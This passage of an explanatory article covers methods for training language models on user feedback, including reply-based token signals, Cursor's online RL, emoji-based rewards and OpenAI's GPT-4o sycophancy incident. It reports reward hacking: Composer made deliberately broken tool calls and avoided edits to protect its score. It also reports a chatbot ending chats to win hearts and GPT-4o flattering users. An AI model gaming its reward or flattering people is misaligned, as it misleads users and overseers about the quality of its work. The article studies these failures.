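3. Put the user's reply into the prompt, labelled as a future message, and calculate the probabilities again.
4. Train the model to make a token more likely if the reply raised its probability, and less likely if the reply lowered it.

The training signal for each token is

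ln(probability with the reply / probability without it).

In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 3%, the comma's signal is ln(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3.0, so training strongly discourages it. If the probability of "YES" rises from 70% to 90%, its signal is about +0.25, so training mildly encourages it.

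Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 conversations, selected because they seemed to contain feedback. Qwen3-8B's IFEval score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, or about six more prompts out of 541. The other three gained between 0.2 and 1.3 points. Each gain could easily be luck, though the fact that all four rose is mildly encouraging. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered its score from 81.9% to 73.2%, so any benefit came from the users' replies.

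The method has a drawback for standing instructions, because the researchers kept only the last five messages before each answer. If a customer writes "I said two sentences" at turn 40, the training example may contain the complaint but not the original rule. The model would then learn to write short answers when no limit appears in its context, rather than to follow a limit set 40 turns earlier.

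Adapting a model to one user's taste may be fine if nobody else uses it. In a further experiment, a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers chatted with Qwen3-4B while the model trained on the user's replies. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. The trained model did at least as well as one with the user's preferences written into its prompt. Training can apparently replace a standing instruction in this narrow setting. But a company that serves millions of people with one model can't let one customer's taste decide how the model answers everyone else.

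Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that in about 27% of user messages in the WildChat conversations, the user tried again and gave some feedback on the previous answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

A judge compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, on conversations kept out of training, for how well they followed the user's request. Llama's answers won 30.6% of the time before training and 45.5% after. Most of that gain didn't depend on users' complaints, since the win rate still reached 41.3% when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the old answer or the complaint.

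### When corrections make a model worse

Liu and colleagues found that the content of complaints can do harm. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to real requests and trained older, weaker models to imitate them. These are the results for Mistral 7B with requests from WildChat:

| Training answers | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | −19.0 |
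| New answers to random requests | 6.0 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 5.8 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.3 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised scores slightly on short questions and lowered them by 20 points on the harder ones. One explanation the researchers suggest is that WildBench's requests are mostly clear and specific, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may stick less closely to what the user wrote.

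The two studies differ in several ways, but filtering probably explains much of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor rewrites and conversations. Their method improved the overall score by about 23 points with this filter and by 2.5 points without it. Some users give bad advice or contradict their own earlier request, and a rewrite that follows such feedback is no better than the original.

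### Building new cases around a failure

A company that has only a handful of real examples of a problem, or lacks permission to train on them, can write new ones. Jin and colleagues did this for mathematics, starting from 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had already marked the faulty steps. For each, they built a short conversation in which a user poses the problem, the model gives the wrong solution, and the user says something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" without giving the right answer. The model then revised its solution, and they trained it to prefer the revision.

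Average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Accuracy rose even on science questions, although the training conversations covered only mathematics.

When a model fails to follow steps in order, a developer could turn that failure into many cases by changing the steps, adding a third, or having the customer volunteer an email address before being asked. Dong and colleagues similarly made a small model more reliable by training it on variants of a prompt in their work on IFEval++. The new cases should also include prompts where order doesn't matter. Otherwise, the model may learn to ask for a name and an email before telling someone the shop's opening hours.

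### Products that train on accepted edits

Coding products get feedback without asking for it, because they can see whether a programmer keeps the model's work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training a model that suggests code as the programmer types. In a simplified version of their reward, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

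0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers who find bad suggestions distracting, but it doesn't mean the suggested code got better.

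The signal is also crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of this system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the suggestion is good and the programmer is still checking it.

Cursor uses the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits whole projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

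1. Collect billions of tokens from programmers' sessions with the current model.
2. Turn their reactions into rewards and update the model.
3. Run a set of tests to catch anything that has become worse.
4. Release the new version if it passes, and start again.

In a live comparison, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and programmers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, and the company that sells the product reported them.

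Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Training originally discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A test for unrequested edits would have scored this habit highly. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

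An accepted edit also doesn't prove that the model followed its instructions. A programmer may accept code that works without noticing that it breaks a naming rule in the project's rule file.

### Rewarding approval

Praise is easier to collect than corrections, and riskier to train on. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each:

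| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats, sometimes writing goodbye several times in a row before the user had finished.

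OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, eleven days after it launched GPT-4.1. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

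Before the release, each change had looked good by itself, the new version had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

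OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Thumbs-up ratings seem less trustworthy. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a model for agreeing to do something it should have refused. Using complaints to find problems is probably safer than training a model to win approval.

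Another difficulty with standing instructions is that the person who rates the answer often isn't the one who wrote the rule. A customer may prefer five sentences to two and be glad to get the support number. If OpenAI trained on that customer's thumbs-up, it would teach the model to break the developer's rules. Han and colleagues saw a similar problem when their reward model sometimes gave lower scores to answers that had rightly refused a request.

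### Side effects and ageing tests

The people who complain aren't a random sample of users. OpenAI gives eligible developers up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models if they share their prompts. At GPT-4.1's launch prices, a million tokens are worth between $2 and $8, which may be enough to attract students but not large companies such as banks. Companies on Enterprise contracts can't share their prompts this way. The shared data therefore probably contains too many small projects and too few large customer-service systems.

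In the redpointai interview, Pokrass answered a related worry by saying that ordinary users will do in a year what the most demanding users do today. That may be true of long documents and coding agents, but it is harder to believe about tastes, such as how long an answer should be. Variety among users helps in any case. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users who each contributed a few conversations than from the same amount of data from ten users.

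Fixing one problem can cause another. Training on users' replies raised Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score for general quality from 37.9 to 46.1, but lowered its score on hard maths and coding prompts from 9.0 to 7.8. To catch such side effects, Cursor runs its other tests before every release. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to add a test for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. These tests catch only the side effects that someone has thought of, so it also makes sense to take testers seriously when they say something feels off.

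Tests also stop being useful after about three months, by Pokrass's estimate, because models improve so quickly. OpenAI spent about three months building the tests for GPT-4.1, then three months training the model and one month on trials with developers. On those figures, a test could be nearly obsolete by the time the model it helped develop comes out. Once every model passes a test, it can't show further progress, but it's still worth running because if the score for ordered instructions suddenly drops from 99% to 90%, an update has broken something.

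### Consent and privacy

By default, OpenAI doesn't train on what businesses send through its API, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Only the owner of an organisation's account can turn on data sharing, for all projects or selected ones, and can turn it off later.

The owner also agrees on behalf of other people. When the customer-service company shares its prompts, it shares what its customers typed about their refunds, and those customers may not know that OpenAI is involved. OpenAI makes developers responsible for having the necessary permissions, which they confirm by sharing, and asks them to leave out anything sensitive or confidential. That is hard to do with support chats, because customers will type in their address or describe a medical problem without being asked.

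Removing names only partly solves this. Pokrass said on the podcast that OpenAI scrubs prompts of any identifying data, but in its written terms OpenAI promises only to take steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in training datasets. The written version is more believable, because a message about a wheelchair that arrived broken at a small hotel on a particular date can identify someone without containing a name.

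Using a customer's conversation as a test prompt is less risky than training on it, because a model can't repeat a conversation it never trained on. For the complaint about steps in the wrong order, OpenAI wouldn't need the customer's words for testing or training. A researcher could read the failed conversation, write a new one with an invented customer and the same two steps, and delete the original.
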